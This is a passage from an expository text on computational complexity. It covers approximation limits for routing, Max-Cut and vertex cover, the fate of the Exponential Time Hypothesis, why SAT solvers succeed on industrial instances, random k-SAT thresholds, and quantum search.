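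The proof depends on fares that break the triangle rule. If the traveller could pass through a city twice, two or more cheap flights might replace a fare of 401. A delivery van may drive past the same address twice, so the proof does not apply to it.

For distances that obey the triangle rule, the best guaranteed ratio has hardly changed from 1.5 in half a century. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reports that Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan reduced it by slightly more than 10⁻³⁶, and that later work increased the reduction to about 10⁻³⁴. Guaranteeing a ratio below 123/122 is NP-hard. So if P and NP differ and the shortest route is 97 kilometres, no polynomial-time method with a fixed ratio can guarantee less than about 97.8. The dispatcher's limit of 120 kilometres requires a ratio of about 1.24, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time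 method can guarantee that.

Gupta and colleagues lowered the guaranteed ratio for *graphic* distances from 7/5, where it had stood since 2012, to 89/64, or about 1.39. Graphic distances count the links on the shortest path through a network, as if every street block had the same length. Their method compares each route with a lower bound from a relaxed version of the problem, in which a tour may use fractions of links as long as those crossing the boundary of any group of places add up to at least two. This bound is easy to compute, and it can sometimes show that a particular route is much closer to the shortest than the guaranteed ratio.

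Mathematicians conjecture that the shortest route is never more than 4/3 times this lower bound, and Gupta and colleagues note that it is still open even for graphic distances. A fast method with a ratio of 4/3 would guarantee the dispatcher a route of at most 129 kilometres, which is still too long.

### Max-Cut and Unique Games

Until 2026, many other problems had a similar gap between the best guarantee and the best hardness proof. One was *Max-Cut*, the problem a teacher faces when dividing a class into two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Assigning students at random separates half of these pairs on average. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that does much better.

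Their program first places every pupil on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. A quarrelling pair separated by an angle θ at the centre scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they are at the same point and 1 if they are at opposite ends. The program can find a placement with essentially the highest total score in polynomial time by *semidefinite programming*, a standard optimisation method. The highest total score is at least the number of quarrelling pairs that the best division separates, because putting one room's pupils at each pole is a permitted placement.

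A random plane through the centre then divides the pupils in two, separating a pair at angle θ with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the pair's score is lowest at about 133.6°, where the probability is 0.742, the score is 0.845 and the ratio is about 0.878. The division therefore separates, on average, at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best possible division.

The best NP-hardness proof covered only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. It translated Håstad's equations into small networks called *gadgets*. There can be a limit to what such translations prove. For the version with three rooms, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026) proves that its general criterion cannot give a factor better than 27/29, however large the gadgets are.

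Subhash Khot proposed a stronger starting point in 2002. In a *unique game*, each node of a network gets one of R labels, and each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. For example, the nodes might be clocks with R marks, and a link's rule might be that the second clock is three marks ahead of the first.

If all the notes are consistent, a program can easily solve the puzzle by setting one clock, following the notes to set the rest, and trying another starting mark if necessary. When 1% of the notes are wrong, the errors spread through the network. The *Unique Games Conjecture* states that for any small ε and δ, there is some number of marks for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where a fraction 1 − ε of the notes can hold together from puzzles where at most a fraction δ can. A fast program might therefore be unable to satisfy even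 1% of the notes when 99% of them can hold together.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that translates 3-SAT into unique games with exactly this gap, for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2 (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). A computer has checked a version of the proof. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), that version also includes proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's result about equations.

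In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that the Goemans–Williamson ratio is optimal if the Unique Games Conjecture and a statement about voting systems are both true. Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz soon proved the statement about voting systems. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every constraint satisfaction problem. These problems ask for values that satisfy as many small rules of given types as possible. He showed that if the conjecture held, one standard form of semidefinite programming would give the best possible ratio for each of them. These conclusions are now theorems that assume only that P and NP differ. In a message quoted by Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz points out that OpenAI also released direct proofs for Max-Cut and for constraint problems in general that do not use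 the conjecture.

Another of the direct proofs concerns *Vertex Cover*. Suppose a city wants to place as few cameras as possible at junctions so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. A simple program finds a street with no camera, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street is covered. The streets it picks share no junctions, and every solution needs at least one camera for each of them, so the program uses at most twice the minimum. OpenAI proved that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no fast program has a better constant guarantee.

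These ratios apply to all networks, but better ones are possible for some restricted types. In 2002 Uriel Feige, Marek Karpinski and Michael Langberg beat the 0.878 ratio for Max-Cut on networks where no node has more than a fixed number of links. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) assumes that unique games are hard and proves a limit on such improvements.

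### Problems that stay hard with a great deal of slack

Some problems remain NP-hard even when the threshold is very generous. In graph colouring, a program must colour the nodes of a network so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. Exam timetabling has this form, since two exams with a student in common cannot share a time slot. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, proved that for every fixed k of at least three, finding a colouring with k colours is NP-hard even when three colours are enough. Unless P equals NP, therefore, no fast method can always find a timetable with 100 slots, even when three are known to be enough.

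The *closest vector problem* remains hard even when the permitted error grows with the size of the instance. The task is to find the point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in n dimensions, that is nearest to a given target. Earlier proofs showed that it is NP-hard even to find a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a certain factor of the minimum, for factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. In August 2026, OpenAI proved hardness for a factor that grows as a fixed power of n, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, notes that the proof does not need an assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture.

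Some encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers depend on lattice problems, but the new theorem does not prove them secure because they rely on larger approximation factors, at least around n. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2004 that at factors of about √n and above, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, so NP-hardness at those factors would have consequences that most specialists do not believe.

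The table gives the position in late November 2026. Where a problem asks for the smallest value, the ratios are above 1.

| Problem | Ratio a fast method guarantees | Ratio that is NP-hard to guarantee | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1 − ε for any ε > 0 | exactly 1 | none |
| Routes in the plane | 1 + ε for any ε > 0 | exactly 1 | none |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 | above 7/8 | none |
| Max-Cut | about 0.878 | above about 0.878 | hardness had started above 16/17 |
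| Vertex Cover | 2 | below 2 | hardness had stopped at about 1.41 |
| Routes, graphic distances | 89/64 | below 1153/1152 | guarantee had been 7/5 |
| Routes, triangle rule | 1.5 − 10⁻³⁴ | below 123/122 | none |
| Routes, any distances | no constant | any constant | none |

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not show how much longer than polynomial time a program must take. For n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, whereas 2^√n is only 1,024. To distinguish such cases, researchers assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. A stronger version covers k-SAT, where clauses may have up to k variables, and states that as k grows, the time needed approaches the 2ⁿ steps of trying every setting.

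OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm refutes both. For every fixed k, it solves k-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Here O(...) hides constant factors. Because √log n eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent becomes smaller than cn for every fixed c. The algorithm also counts how many settings satisfy the formula.

The gain over exhaustive search grows extremely slowly. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why for the closely related algorithm that Anthropic published. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K tables and repeatedly merges groups of them. Each level of merging squares the number of tables it can handle and, in the best known version, multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise K to the fourth power. After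 t levels, K has grown to roughly 2^(2ᵗ), while the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2ᵗ), or √log K, which is the source of the square root of the logarithm in the running time.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version with the running time above tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and the version in the main text does the same below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so neither version improves on exhaustive search for any formula that a computer could store.

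Majdoddin reduced the formula size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods. For counting the solutions of a formula with as many clauses as variables, that size fell from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. He also proved, using the main term of the running time, that no algorithm in a class containing all the known versions of Anthropic's construction can outperform earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Better constants will therefore not make this approach practical, and a useful algorithm would need a different idea.

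The theoretical gains are also uneven. By a rough calculation, the travelling salesman problem gains nothing. A formula that spells out the order of n stops needs at least about n log n variables, which makes the exponent in the new running time about n · √log n · log log n. This is more than n, the exponent in existing methods. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that extending the gains to every NP problem would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

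Other problems do translate compactly. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among the problems that gain subexponential algorithms this way. It finds no such benefit for several problems whose solution must be connected, because a natural description of a connected network again takes about n log n variables. The best possible setting for a MAX-3SAT formula can also be found in subexponential time if the number of clauses is proportional to n. Formulas for Max-kSAT, the version with k variables per clause, can have about nᵏ clauses. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that every known translation into 3-SAT adds at least about one variable per clause, so the new algorithm does not help there.

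### Which limits still stand

The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes the support for the lower bounds derived from it but does not prove them false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of them survive in a slightly weaker form under the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no program solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1. OpenAI's algorithm is consistent with this hypothesis because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^0.99.

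For exact shortest routes in the plane, the old hypothesis ruled out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The new one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, rules out exponents of n^0.49, or n to any fixed power below one half. Brunner and colleagues also apply it to approximation. If it is true, there is a fixed ratio below 1 that no program can guarantee for MAX-3SAT with m clauses, even in 2^(m^0.99) steps. Letting a program run for somewhat longer than polynomial time would then not remove this kind of limit.

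The 3SUM conjecture failed in the same month. It held that no method could check whether three of n integers add up to zero in far fewer than about n² steps. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes about n^1.9992. For a million integers, this saves about 1% if constant factors are equal. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture remains open. It holds that no method does much better than comparing every pair in searches such as finding two people, one from each of two lists, who have no interests in common. Chukhin proved a version of it without any assumption, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers.

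The hardness ratios in the table have firmer support than any of these conjectures. Mathematicians have proved that a fast program with a better ratio would imply that P equals NP, so the ratios hold if P and NP differ. The failures of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the 3SUM conjecture don't affect them. The Unique Games Conjecture joined this better-supported group in the same month that the other two failed, although many complexity theorists had doubted it, according to Aaronson.

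Existing methods are far from proving that P and NP differ. Chukhin notes that nobody has even shown that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. If P equals NP, polynomial-time programs could find the best solution to every problem in the table, but the limits from Turing's theorem and the time hierarchy theorem would remain.

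## Are the problems people meet as hard as the worst case?

Whether worst-case hardness matters in practice depends on where the problems come from. Solvers handle some industrial problems with millions of variables but almost always fail on much smaller cryptographic ones. The no-free-lunch theorem suggests that no search method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

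### The no free lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, a result known as the *no free lunch theorem*.

Suppose a hidden function assigns yes or no to each of three points, A, B and C. A search method examines one point at a time, never the same one twice, and stops at the first yes. For each of the eight possible functions, the table shows how many points two different methods examine.

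| A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| no, no, yes | 3 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 3 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |

Both methods succeed at the first point they examine for four functions, at the second for two and at the third for one. Every other method has the same record. Whichever point a method examines first, four of the eight functions have a yes there. If the answer is no, four functions remain, and two of them have a yes at the next point, whichever that is. Earlier answers give no information about the remaining points, so no method can use them to choose a better next point. The same counting applies to any number of points.

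The proof assumes that all eight functions are equally likely. It also assumes that the method can learn about the function only by examining points, whereas a route planner can read all the distances before it starts.

Real problems are very unlike a random choice from all functions. There are 2^1,000,000 yes-or-no functions on a million points, but fewer than 2^10,001 of them can be described in 10,000 bits or fewer. Any function that someone can define in about a thousand characters belongs to this tiny fraction. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar argument by McDermott, that the theorem matters little in practice because people design algorithms for particular kinds of problem.

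But the method still has to suit the problem. Starting at C is a good idea only if C is more likely than the other points to have a yes. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves a limit on how many problems one method can suit. Suppose one point in a million is the target, so a random pick finds it with probability p = 1/1,000,000. The method also receives some information, which may be helpful or misleading. Montañez counts every combination of target and information as a separate problem. Each piece of information then occurs equally often with every target, so the method's average chance of success per pick is exactly p. If its chance is at least q on a fraction f of the problems, the average is at least f · q, so f is at most p/q. For example, a method can succeed with half its picks on at most two problems in a million.

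Most of the problems in this count come with information that has nothing to do with the target. In a later paper, Montañez and colleagues replace the limit p/q with (p + b)/q, where b is the average advantage over random picking that the method gains from its information. If the information is a good guide to the target, b may be large enough for the limit to allow success every time. The theorems therefore show that a successful solver must use some connection between its information and where the solutions are, but not that such connections are rare in practice.

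### Solvers for very large instances

Most modern SAT solvers, which are programs that search for values that satisfy a logical formula, use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver guesses a value for one variable and fills in every value that follows. For example, if x is true and a clause requires "not x or y", y must be true. When the values violate a clause, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. It then undoes some guesses and continues. A single new clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations of values. If the clauses contradict one another even with no guesses in place, the formula has no solution, and the steps that led to the contradiction form a proof of this.

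These solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware verification, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables, as Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. Malik and Zhang (2009) attribute this success to the fact that practical instances are not designed to be hard. A chip designer, for example, has no reason to make the formula difficult.

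Route planning has had similar successes. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the largest road-map instance with a tour proven to be the shortest. The computation ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits, but the team did not need to check every tour. A program called LKH searched for a very short tour, and another, Concorde, calculated a fractional lower bound on the tour's length, of the kind Gupta and colleagues use. Concorde then repeatedly added conditions that every real tour meets but the current fractional answer violates, which raised the bound. Once the bound reaches the length of the best tour found, no shorter tour can exist.

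The result is a 178-day walk that, by the team's estimated walking times, nobody can shorten by even a second. Smaller instances can take very little time to solve. University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found an optimal tour of 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. An instance with 40 delivery addresses is small by comparison.

None of this guarantees that the next large instance will be manageable. Finding an optimal tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments took the equivalent of 97 years on one processor core, while finding an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of computer time. The methods had improved in between, but nobody could have predicted either time from the number of stops.

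### What makes these instances tractable

Route problems are easier than the worst case in large part because good tours mostly connect places that are close together, so a solver can ignore nearly all of the 3.4 billion pairs of bars. The fractional lower bound is also much closer to the length of the shortest tour than in the conjectured worst case, where the ratio is 4/3. David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch found a gap of less than 1% in experiments on random points in the 1990s.

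Researchers have proposed several explanations for why logical formulas met in practice are often easier than the worst case. One is that a formula may have a small *backdoor*, a set of variables whose values make the rest easy to solve. With a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver would face only about a million easy cases. But Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with running time.

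Another explanation is small width, but it doesn't account for the many industrial formulas that are wide and still easy to solve. A formula has small width if its clauses can be arranged in a line so that few variables are in use at any point. A solver can then work along the line while storing little information.

Industrial formulas also tend to have *community structure*, meaning that their variables form clusters with few connections between them. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) cites a moderate correlation between this structure and running time. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that formulas with good community structure are still NP-hard to solve. Adding many separate, easy clusters to a hard formula gives it good community structure without making it easier to solve.

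Singh and colleagues propose a newer measure, the *proofdoor*, for formulas that have no solution. It divides a formula into k chunks and, after each chunk, gives a short summary of everything so far that matters for later chunks. Suppose each summary has at most c clauses, each chunk has width at most w, and each clause in a summary depends on at most s clauses of the previous one. The formula then has a proof of unsatisfiability with about n · 3^(w+s) · k · c steps, where n is the number of variables. If w + s is about log₂ n, the factor 3^(w+s) is about n^1.6, so the proof has polynomial length.

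They show that formulas for checking that a floating-point adder gives the same result for x + y and y + x have small proofdoors, even though they are wide. This accounts for one class of industrial problems, but the theorem assumes that the solver makes suitable choices. A poor division into chunks can make the summaries exponentially long. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi once wrote that nobody understood why the solvers' rules of thumb work so well, and Singh and colleagues still describe a gap between theory and observation.

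### Problems that are hard almost every time

Cryptography needs problems that are hard in almost every instance, because a code that an attacker can break for one key in ten is useless. A computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A program can translate the task of finding the primes into a logical formula of a size that SAT solvers often handle. *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) lists formulas for reversing such one-way calculations among its examples of formulas that should be hard for any feasible search method. A proof that one-way calculations exist would also prove that P and NP differ.

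For a few problems, mathematicians have proved that typical instances are as hard as the worst ones. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, mentions the *permanent* of an n × n matrix. To calculate it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add the products for all possible choices. Suppose the entries are remainders after division by some prime larger than n + 1, and a fast program gives the right answer for almost all random matrices. It can then be used on any matrix A:

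1. Choose a completely random matrix R.
2. Run the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R. Each of these matrices, taken alone, is completely random.
3. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 correct values determine it.
4. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

If the program fails on fewer than one random matrix in 3(n + 1), all n + 1 answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the process a few times then makes an error very unlikely. Calculating permanents is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so no fast program can succeed on almost all random matrices unless P equals NP.

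Miklós Ajtai proved a similar link in 1996 for finding short vectors in lattices, which is one reason cryptographers use lattice problems. Most random problems have no such proof. For example, if a coin toss decides whether each pair among N people are friends, the largest group of mutual friends has about 2 log₂ N members, and a simple method finds a group about half that size. Richard Karp asked in 1976 for a fast method that does better. Gamarnik wrote in 2021 that nobody had found one and that a proof linking this problem to its worst case seemed out of reach.

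### Random formulas near the threshold

Random 3-SAT shows how difficulty can vary within a single problem. Suppose a program generates m clauses at random over n variables. Any given setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ, so the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ. If there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, this average approaches zero as n grows, and almost no formula has a solution. The shift from most formulas having a solution to most having none actually comes earlier, at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

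In experiments, solvers take longest near this threshold. With few clauses, there are many solutions to find, and with many, contradictions appear after fewer guesses. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, and the solver may have to make many guesses before it discovers that one of them was wrong. The problem still does not become easy above the threshold. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that even well above it, proofs of the kind these solvers produce are almost always exponentially long.

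Until 2026, no one had proved that random k-SAT has a fixed threshold for every k. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts that Carenini proved it first and OpenAI soon gave another proof. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, then proved that the threshold for 3-SAT is at most 4.26678429403, in line with a prediction physicists had made more than 20 years earlier. Gamarnik had asked whether formulas just above the threshold might still have settings that violate only a vanishing share of their clauses. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, ruled this out by proving that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, every setting almost certainly violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

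Below the threshold, solutions almost certainly exist, but *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) notes that the proof of the threshold doesn't provide a fast way to find them throughout this range. For large k, the threshold is about 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but Gamarnik's 2021 survey reports that known algorithms stop working at about (2ᵏ/k) ln k. For k = 20, the threshold formula gives about 727,000 clauses per variable, and the formula for known algorithms gives about 157,000.

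### The overlap gap property

A common explanation for such gaps between the solutions that exist and those algorithms can find is the *overlap gap property*. A problem has this property if any two near-best solutions are either very similar or very different.

Gamarnik uses the example of *number partitioning*, where the task is to divide N random weights into two groups with totals as close as possible. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign the weights, and the smallest difference between the totals is typically about √N · 2⁻ᴺ. Suppose a division is acceptable if its difference is at most √N · 2^(−0.9N). Then a given division is acceptable with probability about 2^(−0.9N), and two different divisions are both acceptable with probability about 2^(−1.8N).

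About 2ᴺ · 2^(h(x)N) pairs of divisions differ in the placement of a fraction x of the weights, where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The average number of these pairs in which both divisions are acceptable is therefore about 2^((h(x) − 0.8)N). When x is below about 0.24, h(x) is less than 0.8, so this average approaches zero as N grows. Any two different acceptable divisions therefore almost certainly differ in the placement of at least about 24% of the weights.

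This defeats every *stable* algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. Suppose such an algorithm always found an acceptable division.

1. Take two unrelated lists of weights and change the first into the second in many small steps.
2. The gap also applies to acceptable divisions of different lists along the way, and the acceptable divisions of the first and last lists are far apart.
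3. The algorithm's output moves gradually, so at some step it must differ from the first output by an amount inside the gap.
4. The output at that step cannot be acceptable, which contradicts the assumption.

Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first used this kind of argument against *local* algorithms, which decide about each node of a network by looking only at its surroundings. Later proofs cover algorithms whose outputs are low-degree polynomials in the input data, which include versions of many standard methods. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) extends the approach to Boolean circuits and to Langevin dynamics, a random movement that tends towards better solutions. According to the survey, the property can also rule out QAOA, a quantum optimisation method. For random k-SAT with large k, separate proofs rule out Survey Propagation, which comes from physics and works very well for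 small k, and a version of WalkSAT, a random search program.

Many of these proofs showed only that an algorithm could not succeed almost every time. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) shows that the success rate of low-degree polynomials approaches zero for several problems. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) studies online algorithms, which must make each decision before they see the rest of the input. It notes that hardness for some related problems now also follows from the worst-case difficulty of lattice problems. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) develops a version of the property for quantum problems.

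A problem can have the overlap-gap property and still be solvable by a fast algorithm. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, showed that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the property, even though introductory courses teach fast algorithms for it. These algorithms are not stable, because removing one link can change the shortest path completely. Random systems of odd-or-even equations also have the property, and school algebra solves them quickly.

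Isolated solutions don't always make a problem hard, either. In the *binary perceptron*, the task is to choose +1 or −1 for each of N weights so that many random inequalities hold. Researchers expect almost every solution to be far from all the others, yet fast algorithms can find solutions when there are few enough inequalities. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that a stable algorithm that almost always succeeds will almost never return an isolated solution, so it must be finding the rare solutions that have others nearby. A hardness argument based on typical solutions therefore may not apply to algorithms that find unusual ones.

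### Heavy-tailed running times and restarts

Even on a single instance, a solver that makes random choices can take very different amounts of time from one run to the next. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues ran such solvers repeatedly on the same problems, including filling in partly completed grids so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Some runs finished almost immediately, while others were still going after thousands of times as long. The running times had a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a run taking longer than t falls only like a power of t, such as 1/√t. One explanation is that a wrong early guess can commit the solver to searching a huge set of possibilities that contains no solution.

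Suppose a solver's run takes 1 second with probability 1/2, 4 seconds with probability 1/4, 16 seconds with probability 1/8, and so on. The average time is 1/2 + 1 + 2 + 4 + ... seconds, which is infinite. (On a real instance the series would stop somewhere, but the average could still be enormous.) If the solver gives up after 1 second and starts again with new random choices, it needs two attempts on average, or 2 seconds. Restarting also cuts the chance of taking more than 20 seconds from one in eight to about one in a million.

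The best time to restart depends on the distribution of running times, which the user rarely knows. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that works for any distribution. Its time limits are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and on average it takes longer than the best schedule by at most a roughly logarithmic factor. Modern SAT solvers restart often but keep clauses they have learned, so they don't lose all their earlier work.

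Restarts cannot help if every run is long, as when a formula has no solution and every proof of this is exponentially long. Even when the average running time is short, restarts don't guarantee an answer by a fixed deadline.

### Naming the distribution

A guarantee for typical instances has to specify the distribution they come from. "This solver usually succeeds on 3-SAT" means little by itself, because random formulas with three clauses per variable are easy and those with 4.26 are much harder. Results for one distribution may also reveal little about another. Singh and colleagues note that the ratio of clauses to variables, which strongly affects the difficulty of random formulas, has little to do with the difficulty of industrial ones.

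Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that average running time grows as fast as worst-case time if we name no distribution and assume only that simple instances, those with short descriptions, are more likely. For any planner that always finishes, "the instance with n addresses on which this planner takes longest" is a short description. The worst instance of each size therefore keeps some fixed share of the probability as n grows, and the average running time is at least that share of the worst-case time. Real instances must be favourable in some more specific way than being simple.

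The dispatcher's distribution is hard to describe for a more ordinary reason, a lack of data. If the van serves a town of 10,000 homes, there are about 10¹¹² possible sets of 40 addresses, and a year of deliveries provides only about 300 examples. Statistical methods can draw conclusions from such a sample without a full description of the distribution, but only if future days resemble past ones. Using the planner may itself make future days different. If its routes regularly leave time to spare, the firm may start promising customers one-hour delivery slots, and last year's records contain no days with such slots.

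## Could faster or different machines remove the limits?

The running times so far assume an ordinary computer that performs a billion steps a second. Faster computers allow an exhaustive search to solve only slightly larger problems. Quantum computers extend the range further, but nobody has found a way for them, or for any other physical device, to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

### Doubling the hardware

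A set of n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible settings. If a program tests them all, doubling the hardware lets it handle only one more variable in the same time. At a billion checks a second, a computer can test every setting of 46 variables in a day. A computer twice as fast can handle 47 variables, and one a million times as fast can handle 66.

Using many processors at once has the same effect. With 10²⁰ of them, the search could cover 112 variables in a day. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson's survey of unusual computing proposals, calls a factor of 10²⁰ "peanuts" for 3-SAT formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Faster hardware helps polynomial-time methods much more. If a method takes n³ steps, a computer a million times as fast can handle instances 100 times as large.

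### Grover's quantum search

The state of a quantum computer with n bits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers called *amplitudes*, one for each setting of the bits. Measuring the computer reveals only one setting, although popular accounts often conclude that it can try them all at once. The probability of each setting is the square of its amplitude, so if all the amplitudes are equal, the measurement is a random guess. A useful quantum algorithm has to increase the amplitude of an acceptable setting before the measurement.

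Lov Grover found a way to do this in 1996. Suppose exactly one setting is acceptable. All the amplitudes start equal, and the computer repeats two operations:

1. It runs the checker on all the settings in superposition and reverses the sign of the acceptable setting's amplitude.
2. It replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

With four settings, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The first operation changes the acceptable setting's amplitude to −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. The second operation changes that amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so a measurement is certain to find the acceptable setting after one check.

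With a million settings, each amplitude starts at 0.001. The first round raises the acceptable setting's amplitude to about 0.003, and each of the next rounds adds about 0.002. That amplitude comes close to 1 after about 785 rounds, whereas an ordinary search needs 500,000 checks on average. In general, Grover's method needs about √N checks for N settings, so 2ⁿ settings need about 2^(n/2) checks. The table compares the two searches at a billion checks a second, ignoring constant factors.

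| Variables | Ordinary exhaustive search | Grover's search |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 years | 1 second |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 13 days |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁴³ years | 40 trillion years |

Grover's method therefore doubles the number of variables within reach, but the time still grows exponentially. The table also assumes a quantum computer that performs a billion checks a second without errors. Correcting errors takes so much work that a quadratic gain like Grover's is unlikely to give early machines an advantage, according to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Adding quantum computers also helps less than adding ordinary ones. Splitting the settings evenly among four quantum computers halves the search time, while splitting them among four ordinary computers cuts it to a quarter.

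### The matching lower bound

No quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's if it learns about the problem only by checking settings. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved this in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*.

1. Run it on an instance with no acceptable setting. In each check, the squared amplitudes add up to at most 1, so over T checks they add up to at most T. Some setting therefore has a total of at most T/N.
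2. Now make that setting acceptable. Each check changes the computer's state only in the part that examines this setting. Over all T checks, these changes add up to at most 2T/√N.
3. Later operations cannot magnify the changes, because quantum mechanics is linear and preserves the distance between states.
4. If T is much smaller than √N, the final state is almost the same as when no setting was acceptable. A measurement cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

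Like the no free lunch theorem, this proof leaves out any information an algorithm could get by reading the problem, such as the clauses of a formula. Bennett and colleagues therefore stress that their theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. Even on ordinary computers, the subexponential 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 takes fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, though only on impossibly long formulas.

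Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm exploits the structure of factoring to find a number's prime factors in polynomial time on a quantum computer. It turns the task into a search for a repeating pattern, which quantum computers are good at detecting. A large enough quantum computer could recover two 300-digit primes from their product. But researchers don't expect factoring to be NP-complete, and nobody has found a similar pattern to exploit in NP-complete problems. Quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, however slowly.

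### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

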